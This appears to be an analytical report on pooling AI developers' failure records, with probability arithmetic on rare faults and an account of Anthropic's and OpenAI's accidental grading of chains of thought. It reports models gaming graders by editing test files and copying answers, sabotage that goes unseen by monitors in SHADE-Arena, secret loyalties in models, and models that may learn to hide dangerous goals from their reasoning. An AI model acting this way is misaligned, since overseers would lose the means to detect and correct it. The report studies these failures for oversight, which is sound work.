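|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120 | 3 | 10 |
| Birch | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Cedar | 200 | 11 | 0 |
| Dogwood | 150 | 0 | 5 |
| All four | 560 | 14 | 75 |

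If the body saw only the bottom row, it would learn that the problem affected at least 2.5% of runs. It would not learn that two companies had the problem, which makes it a likely failure pattern, or that Birch's zero means little because most of its logs are useless. Secrecy makes companies willing to answer, but it can also hide the most useful part of their answers.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain with only four companies, since any three could subtract their own counts from the total to get the fourth. *FedReady* (2026), a study of AI agents that set up federated research, warns that even totals leak information and that the leaks add up over repeated queries. If the body asked for the count through June and then through July, the difference would expose any run that finished in July. Adding random noise would hide such details, but because noise is meant to conceal whether any single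 record is present, it could also hide the one bad training run the analyst may be looking for. It may be better to let a trusted body see each company's figures under a strict duty of confidence.

The body must also trust the companies' records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) mentions that an owner could cheat an audit by deleting logs or substituting a different model, and leaves checks against this to future work. Until such checks exist, somebody would need the right to visit the company and compare its answer with the files.

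More fundamentally, the analyst has to know what to ask. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), a paper on auditing online platforms, finds that a related technique, federated learning, cannot support exploratory research. Federated learning also requires every participant to build compatible systems. The analyst could have sent her search for false test reports to all four companies as a federated query, but she thought of the search only after reading an Alder transcript closely. Tracing the cause then required browsing records of training changes and questioning engineers, and counts cannot replace that work.

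Running all four models on the same tasks would require another arrangement, because the companies want to protect their models and the testers want to protect their questions. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator cannot look into. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot that the non-profit ran with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests frontier models. The pilot used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports an evaluation that went further by using a commercial model. The tools exist, but companies would still have to agree to let outsiders use them routinely.

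### Why rivals and outsiders might look harder

All these designs assume that whoever holds the records will answer honestly. In Forethought's comparison of one project with several, Hadshar and Davidson worry about an owner who would not answer honestly. Their most serious example is a secret loyalty, in which a model serves everyone normally but would side with a particular person or faction when it mattered, perhaps to help them seize power. They think a secret loyalty would probably be easier to install undetected if there were only one project, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose it.

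People learn to find hidden loyalties in models largely by training frontier models themselves. If developers merged into a single project, most people with this skill would work for it, and the training records that might reveal a loyalty would belong to the people who had put it there. Pooling all the evidence would help an honest owner find failures, but it would also let a dishonest owner control everything an investigator would need.

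Rivals have both the skill and a motive to scrutinise each other, since a competitor's scandal can bring them customers. Arnold and Llerena offer some evidence that they do. After the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful public questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, alongside academics and other sceptics. But they were working from facts the two companies had already published, so the episode is better evidence of rivals' interest than of their ability to find hidden faults. According to Kara's brief, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves.

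Rivals also have limited access. They can test a product on sale, but they could not find a secret loyalty in a model that a company uses only internally. They also have an incentive to publicise only the failures their own models don't share. Three of the four model families had the false test reports, so only the owner of Dogwood, the fourth, would have gained by publicising them. Hadshar and Davidson themselves expect competition to produce safer systems only to the extent that customers want safety and can recognise it.

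### Blind spots, theft and need-to-know

One organisation may also miss faults that several would catch, even if everybody in it is honest. Suppose a team's tests miss a certain fault 30% of the time. If four teams with unrelated methods examine the same model, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But suppose the teams have learned from the same people and use similar tools, so that 20% of the time none of them can detect the fault. Each team still misses it 30% of the time overall, but the chance that all four miss it rises to about 20%.

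Extra teams therefore help much more if they look for failures in different ways. A single project could employ four teams, but shared managers, software and habits would tend to make them alike. Separate companies start with more variety, but they waste much of it by keeping unreleased models to themselves, because teams cannot catch failures that the others missed if each sees only its own model.

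Theft is a more familiar objection to putting everything in one place. Hadshar and Davidson leave open whether a single project would be more secure overall. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably the best protection a government can offer. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and if it were larger than all the present companies combined, it would have more people and buildings to protect.

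Failure records add to the risk, because an archive of how every frontier model goes wrong also shows people how to attack them. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaws would attract people looking to exploit unfixed ones. FLARE-AI does not keep the reports it sends. Gekker and colleagues want any sharing centre to protect its own systems as a high-value asset. The objection therefore applies to a central archive regardless of who runs it. Federated queries partly avoid the problem by leaving the records where they are.

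Strong security would also tend to divide the pool again. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies handling sensitive work apply a need-to-know rule, so that even staff with a security clearance can open only what their role requires. A government-backed project would surely adopt something similar, and the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would do so from the start. Such a rule is especially awkward for someone looking for unknown patterns, since the analyst could not have shown that she needed Birch's transcripts until she had searched them and found the fault.

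### How supporters of a single project reply

Supporters of a single project can answer that it need not rely on its managers to find their own mistakes. It could have an internal audit team that has its own budget, can open any file, and reports to a board the managers do not control. It could also have two audit teams and reward each for finding what the other missed, which would recreate some of the rivalry between separate developers. Exempting auditors from need-to-know restrictions would solve much of the problem those restrictions create.

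Mandatory escalation, which Hastings-Woodhouse describes in detail, would stop managers from failing to pass on warnings. It would work well against negligence, but it would not work against a secret loyalty that the leaders themselves had ordered unless warnings also went to somebody outside the project, such as a legislature or a partner government.

Hadshar and Davidson answer that such checks would be a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to worry about its survival. A project with enormous power could weaken or ignore its auditors. This is a strong point, but competition also depends partly on policy. Companies can merge, agree to keep quiet about a common problem, or fall so far behind the leader that their scrutiny no longer matters.

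Outside inspectors would be harder for the project's leaders to control, but outside inspection has been limited so far. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's institute has no regulatory power, receives no information about how companies train the leading models, and shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Supporters of a single project can fairly respond that its founding law or treaty could give inspectors the access that companies have refused, and that one organisation is easier to inspect than five.

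The inspectorate would still have to recruit staff. Most staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to work there. If one project employed nearly everyone with frontier experience, the inspectorate would have to hire from the project it was inspecting, and those recruits might hope to return. A merger plan that relies on inspectors should therefore include funding for an independent body with its own models and compute, so that people could learn the work outside the project.

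### Where sharing and rivalry conflict

People who want companies to share records and people who trust rivals to expose each other both oppose a merger, but their remedies can conflict. Rivals put pressure on each other through publicity, while a sharing arrangement gets companies to be candid by promising confidentiality. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, may use what they learn from each other only for listed safety and security purposes.

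Suppose Dogwood's owner learned through such an exchange that Alder made false test reports. It could check its own models for the fault, but it could not use the information to win Alder's customers, and it might hesitate to tell a journalist. Without the exchange, Dogwood's engineers might have found the fault by testing Alder themselves and published it. A badly written agreement could therefore silence the people best able to criticise a company. Members should keep the right to publish anything they discover independently, and an exchange should release its main findings after a fixed delay.

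Sharing can also make companies more alike. If an exchange shares the best tests, monitors and reward code, every member improves, but they also start to miss the same things, and the chance that all of them overlook a fault rises from the 0.8% in the example towards the 20%. Dogwood was useful to the analyst because its team had not scored models on their written summaries. If an exchange had recommended scoring summaries to everyone, all four families would probably have had the fault, and the analyst might have mistaken it for a normal trait of language models.

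An exchange could limit this by sharing descriptions of faults more freely than fixes. It could tell every member what went wrong and how to reproduce it, and leave each to work out its own fix. Companies would duplicate some work, and a few would fix the fault badly, but their different results would show which fixes worked. If attackers were already using a security hole, this approach would be reckless, and the exchange would have to send everyone the same fix at once.

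## How much pooling helps in finding rare failures

The case for a single project starts from the premise that some failures are too rare or scattered for any one developer to recognise. Simple probability shows when this is likely. The benefit of pooling ranges from large to almost none, depending on how rare the fault is and whether several developers' models have it.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

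Say a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, so that a fault in one makes it no likelier in the next. The chance that one run is free of the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the fault occurs in 1 run per 200,000, a developer with 200,000 runs has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. In the other 37% of cases, the model has the fault but it doesn't appear in the developer's logs.

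The same formula shows which failure rates a clean log can rule out. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n runs contain no failures, rates above about 3/n are excluded with 95% confidence. So 200,000 clean runs exclude only rates above about 1 in 67,000, while a million clean runs from five developers would exclude rates above about 1 in 333,000. The rule also applies to an audit of reward code. If a random sample of 300 programs is clean, up to 1% of the rest could still have a flaw.

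A single strange transcript rarely alerts anybody, since it looks like a fluke. Suppose five developers have 200,000 runs each, a fault affects all their models in 1 run per 200,000, and staff suspect a pattern only after three sightings. Each developer will see the fault once on average. The chances of seeing it zero, one or two times are about 37%, 37% and 18%, which leaves an 8% chance of three or more. The chance that at least one of the five developers reaches three is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. If the developers pool their records, they will have five sightings on average and about an 88% chance of at least three.

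The gain is much smaller for faults that are more common or rarer than this:

| Fault rate | One given developer sees three | At least one of the five sees three | The pool sees three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 76% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 8% | 34% | 88% |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 1.4% |

Pooling five equal archives lets analysts find faults that are about five times rarer, but a single developer with a million runs would do just as well. Some developers already have far more. OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs, and even ten million would give a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least three times if it occurs in about 1 in 1.6 million runs. Pooling would therefore help small developers and outside researchers most. For the largest companies, it would matter mainly for extremely rare faults, though some of those could be the most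 dangerous.

The pool's advantage also depends on developers ignoring a fault until they have seen it three times. The chance that at least one of the five developers sees the fault is 99.3%, with or without a pool. If the developers all reported single unexplained cases to a common body, and described them in the same way, that body could add them up and reach three sightings as often as a merged company would.

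A real search may need a failure to appear more than three times before catching it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking, and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would catch any that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of catching every new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 samples. Five companies that pooled samples of that size could lower the limit to about 1 in 175,000 for a failure they all shared.

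Pooling would probably still miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to contain it, and the formula gives a chance of about 10%. Five such simulations would raise this to only 39%. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from situations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate. If a company can guess which situations those are, sampling this way could help more than a fivefold increase in data.

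The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so it overstates how much a developer learns from running the same few tasks thousands of times. Some faults appear only in situations that the developer's tests never include. Other companies' customers might bring different situations, in which case their runs would reveal more than the same number of additional runs by the developer.

### When the models differ

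The 88% figure is for a fault that occurs equally often in all five developers' models. If only one developer's training method causes the fault, the other four add 800,000 runs but no sightings, so the pool is no more likely to reach three sightings than that developer's own runs are.

The clean runs become useful once somebody has found the fault. If the fault were equally common everywhere, the chance of three sightings all coming from the same company would be 1 in 25. By the rule of three, the other companies' 800,000 clean runs suggest that their models have the fault in fewer than about 1 run per 267,000. Investigators would have good reason to look for something the affected company does differently.

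Alder's owner would have had about 80 cases of false test reports in 200,000 runs, more than enough to notice a pattern without other companies' records. Those records mattered because they showed the contrast with Dogwood, which a single pooled rate would have hidden. If the four families contributed equal numbers of runs, the pooled rate would be 30.5 per 100,000, which is too low for three of them and about 15 times too high for Dogwood.

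Rates can change almost as much within one company. Williams and colleagues measured hateful output in four models that OpenAI released within about seven months. They found 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5, 38.0 in GPT-5.1, 17.8 in GPT-5.2 and 39.0 in GPT-5.4. An archive would therefore be of little use, even to its owner, if it didn't record which version produced each transcript.

Careless pooling can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a browser tool raises the rate of a fault at two companies, from 5 to 10 cases per 10,000 runs at the first and from 80 to 100 at the second. Each company has 100,000 runs, but the first uses the tool in 90% of them and the second in only 10%. In the pooled data, there are 190 faults in the 100,000 runs with the tool and 725 in the 100,000 without it, so the tool appears to prevent the fault. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Hammad, Davis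 and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that merging drug trials without tracking which trial each patient came from can produce it. Comparing runs within each company before combining the results avoids the problem.

### Whether developers' models share faults

Pooling adds cases only if different developers' models go wrong in the same way. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often with more accurate models and with models that had a common background. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

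AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers to hard science questions, but there were only 12 such cases, too few to rule out chance.

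There is less evidence about agents that misbehave than about models that answer quiz questions wrongly. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* collects examples of models cheating their graders. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a test file so that every test would pass. OpenAI's o3 searched the scoring system for answers the system had already calculated. DeepSeek-R1, early in its training, found ways around the rules on how to format its reasoning. The general fault is the same in all three, but the methods differ, so a search for edited test files would have caught only the first.

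In another case, models from several developers used the same trick. Commit0 is a coding test that removes most of a program and asks an agent to rewrite it. The test's creators had left the program's edit history in place, so agents could look up the original code and copy it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, discovered this while comparing the actions of different models. After the maintainers removed the history, scores fell for five models from four developers. One dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the others dropped by about 12 points each. The cause was the test, and no developer's training record would have revealed it.

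Models from different developers therefore share faults, at least common ones. These studies cannot show whether the models also share faults as rare as 1 in 200,000, the rate at which the arithmetic favours pooling.

### When nobody has counted the runs

Public incident databases rarely count the uneventful runs, and drug regulators have the same difficulty, because doctors report side effects without saying how many patients took the drug safely. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem with the share for other products. Here is an invented example about agents that delete users' files:

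| | Reports of deleted files | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Other models | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. *Safety Evaluation of the Combination with Dexrazoxane and Anthracyclines* lists a rule from Britain's medicines regulator that counts a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Alder's chi-squared is about 50, so its result easily qualifies.

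But Alder could still be the safer product. If its 1,000 reports came from 10 million runs and the other 4,000 came from 4 million, Alder had 3 reported file deletions per million runs and the other products had 5. Its ratio is high because its users reported far fewer other problems per run. A sharing regime could avoid this mistake by requiring companies to report how many runs they recorded. Companies have this count, while drug regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug.

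Uneven reporting also distorts the ratio. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, note that press coverage and lawsuits change how often people report a side effect, and that several people may report the same case. Reports tend to rise just after a drug's launch and then fall, a pattern that *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the Weber effect. A newly released AI model could look worse than its predecessor for the same reason.

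A popular product can also hide a fault in a less popular one. If half of all reports concern one agent that often deletes files, another agent with the same fault will look normal beside it. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* repeated its analysis with other comparison groups because one drug made up 51.3% of the original group. Important cases of this masking are uncommon in large databases, but they mostly affect rarely reported events, which a pool is supposed to reveal.

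Large databases also make false alarms more likely, because they allow so many comparisons. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to describe the failures in about 5,000 coding sessions and grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. Checking five developers for each category would take 2,690 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 135 would look suspicious by luck alone.

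Drug monitoring has produced several kinds of false alarm. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues describe one in which statins, which lower cholesterol, appeared to be linked to the nerve disease ALS, but later studies did not confirm the link. They also report that signal detection becomes less precise over a drug's life, as reports grow in number and variety. Ratios sometimes track real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* cites a study in which they correlated with measured risks for 15 pairs of drugs and side effects, but the test was easy because the researchers had chosen pairs that regulators already considered dangerous. An AI safety body should use such ratios to decide which transcripts to read, and draw conclusions only after someone has read them.

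### Whether data or analysis is scarce

The five-developer example also assumes that staff recognise every sighting. If they recognise only a fraction q, the expected number of recognised sightings is n × p × q. If a pool of a million runs has monitors that recognise one sighting in five, its chance of reaching three recognised sightings is only 8%, the same as for one developer whose monitors recognise every sighting. If the pool's monitors recognise half of the sightings, the chance is about 46%. For a fault that every model has, a company would gain as much from raising the share of sightings its monitors recognise from 10% to 50% as from joining a pool of five. Better monitors would also help it find faults that only its own model has, and pooling would not.

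People cannot read every run an AI agent produces. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that annotating 800 long runs by hand would cost too much, and instead used an AI agent that could open the files, run the code and cite evidence for each fault. *Wink* (2026) used AI classifiers to measure known kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,000 runs a day, or 10% of a coding agent's traffic. That is enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but for rare faults, searching all of the traffic would provide ten times the data without involving another company.

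OpenAI has tried a broader search. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that check ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood has worsened, then assess whether the model did something wrong. The judges have reviewed millions of conversations in several languages, and they group the problems they find by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, the model kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

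The judges were not told what to look for, but they found differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that were already known from users and OpenAI's own tests, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. More capable judges did better, and Sheahan concludes that models from only a year earlier were not good enough for this work. Finding known differences is easier than finding unknown ones. The method also depends on users' reactions, so it would miss an agent that misbehaves while working alone. Still, the result shows that one company can compare several models without a rival's records.

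AI judges can miss problems they don't already know about. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up a coding test's answer in a program's edit history, the model called this routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. A newer judge might do better, but AI judges could similarly miss any fault that nobody has yet described. Incident descriptions from other companies could therefore improve a company's monitors even if they came without transcripts.

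Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, groups similar actions and shows people which ones are unusually common in one set of runs compared with others. It doesn't judge whether the actions are right or wrong. In three tests, reviewers using it reached a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times faster than by random reading. Removing the comparison between sets made a large difference only in the test that compared the same OpenAI model on normal and impossible tasks, where the average rose from 4 actions to 62. In the two tests that compared models from different developers, removing it hardly mattered, though the reviewers had been told which model to search. This kind of comparison would also miss a fault that all models had equally often.

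Transcript analysis can also find faults in the testing software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used AI to search agents' logs and found shortcuts that the scores did not reveal, along with a serious bug in the code connecting agents to one test. The team found the bug after it had finished evaluating the agent, using only data it already had.

OpenAI's experience with "calculator hacking" is similar. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. The fault was fairly common, and in GPT-5.4 it occurred in about 1 reply per 2,800. OpenAI did not need anyone else's data to find it, but this is only one case, and better analysis is most likely to catch common faults.

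Data may eventually become the scarcer resource as analysis takes less work. Li and colleagues devised a method that developers can use to decide when to stop testing, based on whether the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen level. To get below 10%, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions when every session was checked against correct answers. With an AI judge and occasional checks, they needed 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions, because the method has to allow for the judge's mistakes.

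Their data also suggests that failures come in many rare kinds. At most 1,033 failed sessions fell into 538 categories, fewer than two per category on average. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tested 22 agent set-ups and explained why they failed, condensed 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions. Both results depend on how finely the software divides failures, since broader categories would contain more cases. But if most kinds of failure really do appear only once or twice in thousands of runs, any one company would see many of them fewer than three times, even with excellent analysis.

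### Judges that miss the same things

Shared blind spots are as much of a problem for AI judges as for teams of testers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 openly available models from five families that judged whether statements were true. If two judges make mistakes at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both are wrong together is:

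p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the experiment. If each judge misses 10% of faults, then by the formula both miss 4.2% of faults at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26. Halving each judge's miss rate to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower the share that both miss to 2.0%.

The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Pairs of judges from the same family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. These results weaken the case for relying on several companies'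 monitors to catch each other's misses. A company would usually gain more from a better judge than from adding a second one from a different family.

Human experts are also an imperfect standard. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents and reached only fair agreement on severity. With revised instructions, the best AI model matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classification schemes. A pool could therefore use AI to sort its reports consistently, but ten incidents are too few to show how the AI would classify a rare and unfamiliar fault.

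### A test that could settle the matter

Developers could estimate how much pooling helps by studying faults they have already confirmed. For each fault, an auditor would count the sightings in each company's archive on the day somebody first recognised it. If one archive typically held dozens, that company had enough data and failed to analyse it. If each archive held one or two and the total was much larger, a pool would have helped. The auditor could get the counts through a federated query and use them to correct the impression left by public incident numbers, which include only what companies found and chose to disclose.

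This would still leave out faults that nobody has found. To include them, several developers could plant artificial faults in copies of their archives, at rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million. Some faults would appear in every archive and others in only one. Teams with equal staff, AI judges and compute would then search for them. One team per company would see only that company's archive, others would also exchange incident descriptions and counts, and a pooled team would have every transcript and training record. The organisers would record how many planted faults each arrangement found, how many false alarms it raised and how often it identified the cause.

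The case for a single project depends on the pooled team doing much better than the teams that exchange descriptions and counts, especially at identifying causes. If the sharing teams found nearly as many faults, sharing would provide most of the benefit without a merger. If the isolated teams did almost as well once they had better AI judges, companies should spend money on reading their own logs before negotiating for access to anyone else's.

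## The same training error at Anthropic and OpenAI

A case from the spring of 2026 allows a rough version of that comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI had each mistakenly let the systems that score their models during training read the models' chains of thought. Each company had all of its own training records and none of the other's. The case is therefore evidence about what comparing companies could add and about how much a company notices in records it already has.

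### Why developers try not to grade the reasoning

Training with a grader that can read the chain of thought may teach a model to hide bad behaviour. A model penalised for planning to fake a test result can avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought and still faking the result. Monitors that read the chain of thought then no longer detect the cheating.

Those monitors are worth protecting. In a 2025 study, OpenAI let a monitor read the reasoning, actions and outputs of an agent that had to make unit tests pass, and the monitor was very good at spotting attempts to subvert the tests. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why reasoning is so informative: models have to write out their steps to solve hard problems, and they struggle to leave information out even when told to. He lists direct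 or indirect pressure from training among the things that could make reasoning less informative.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In a December amendment to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) clarified that it had followed its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a technical error let the model's reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task. Most of these episodes came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

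Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, which it had released only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, says that reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives no percentage for either.

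Opus 4.6 therefore had both errors, and in February Anthropic had reported only the smaller one. Anthropic had missed the far larger error in the same model, rather than fixing a problem and later reintroducing it. A thorough search in early February might still have come too late for much of Mythos's training. The forum post *joanv's shortform* quotes Mythos's system card as dating the model's first internal use to 24 February. But Anthropic added new training tasks after its staff had tried the model, so a search could at least have protected the later training.

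Showing reasoning to reward code is not always harmful. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will ignore the reasoning. But in some cases the code included preference models, AI models trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and any text they received could affect their scores. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos reasons.

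Some of its tests are reassuring. When researchers replaced Mythos's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding a code in its choice of words. But a model can also conceal things by leaving them out, and a paraphrase would not reveal the omission.

SHADE-Arena, a test of secret sabotage, is more relevant to omissions. It gives an agent a long main task and a harmful side task, and tells it to do both without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic suggested that the drop might be because it had trained the newer models on earlier models' reasoning, and because the newer models sometimes think aloud in their answers. The larger error is another possible explanation, since Anthropic does not list Opus 4.5 among the affected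 models. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only a lead, like the analyst's comparison of Alder with Dogwood. Retraining Opus 4.6 with corrected reward code would be a much better test of whether the error caused the drop.

In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic still considers this ability low, and it never assumed that reasoning text fully describes what a model is doing. Its overall judgement of the model's risk did not depend much on the chain of thought, so the error weakened one of several sources of evidence.

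### Praise for OpenAI, then OpenAI's disclosure

Redwood Research, one of the small organisations that review developers' safety work, responded within about a week with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). The response thanks Anthropic for its openness but treats the errors as signs of poor engineering discipline. It also mentions Claude Opus 4, an earlier model whose reasoning Anthropic had exposed to graders, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

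In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning. It did so because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down their intent to misbehave, and because it had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard to keep training from affecting the chain of thought.

OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders, which were also language models, had been able to read the reasoning of the models they scored. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes.

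The praise did come first. Redwood Research's site index shows that the post about Anthropic was last changed on 14 April and the review of OpenAI's disclosure on 7 May. The review quotes the earlier post and covers a draft that OpenAI had shared with Redwood the week before.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Anthropic clarifies that it did not train on Opus 4.5's reasoning |
| By 6 February 2026 | Anthropic reports the smaller error in Opus 4.6 |
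| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start to use an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic reports the 8% error |
| By 14 April | Redwood criticises Anthropic and praises OpenAI |
| Early May | OpenAI reports its own error, and Redwood reviews the evidence |

The order of these events does not show that Anthropic's disclosure led OpenAI to search. Redwood does not say what prompted OpenAI to build its detector, and the efforts Redwood had heard about in April could have led to it even without the disclosure.

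The percentages also don't show that Anthropic's error was worse. Anthropic counted episodes in which reward code could see the reasoning, while OpenAI counted episodes that used the affected grader. Redwood was also unsure whether the 1.5% covered all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning or only part of it. Without the total number of episodes at each company, outsiders can't tell which company exposed more reasoning.

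### What OpenAI tested, and what Redwood could not judge

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways. First, it compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. Second, it tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect certain things from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, it deliberately graded reasoning in experiments at various scales, and the properties it measured did not change. In all but one of these experiments, OpenAI graded more samples than it had graded by accident for any released model.

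Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining concern was mainly about rare statements. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3% chance that training had taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a wish for power.

The comparison of graders could easily miss such an effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI could not have noticed if access changed 1% of the scores. Redwood suggested a more sensitive measure, which divides the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access by the normal spread of scores during training.

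Redwood gave an example of what might slip through. Suppose the model admits to a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only then. The model could gradually learn to stop admitting the goal, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. These admissions would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood's post gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high for this example but correct if the grader reacts in 1% of the affected episodes.)

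The total number of episodes determines whether so few could change a model, but OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If so, a grader that reacted in 1% of the affected episodes would have influenced up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly grading damages the reasoning had used.

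OpenAI's experiments partly address this worry, because most involved grading more samples than the accidents did. But they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might stop making rare admissions faster or slower than those properties change. Redwood wants OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the ones Redwood fears will be lost.

OpenAI staff also told the reviewer that they considered the example unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Without those reasons, the reviewer found the post very reasonable if the missing information would support OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had chosen its evidence to persuade readers. An inspector with access to samples of the reasoning and the number of episodes could have reduced this uncertainty without publishing either.

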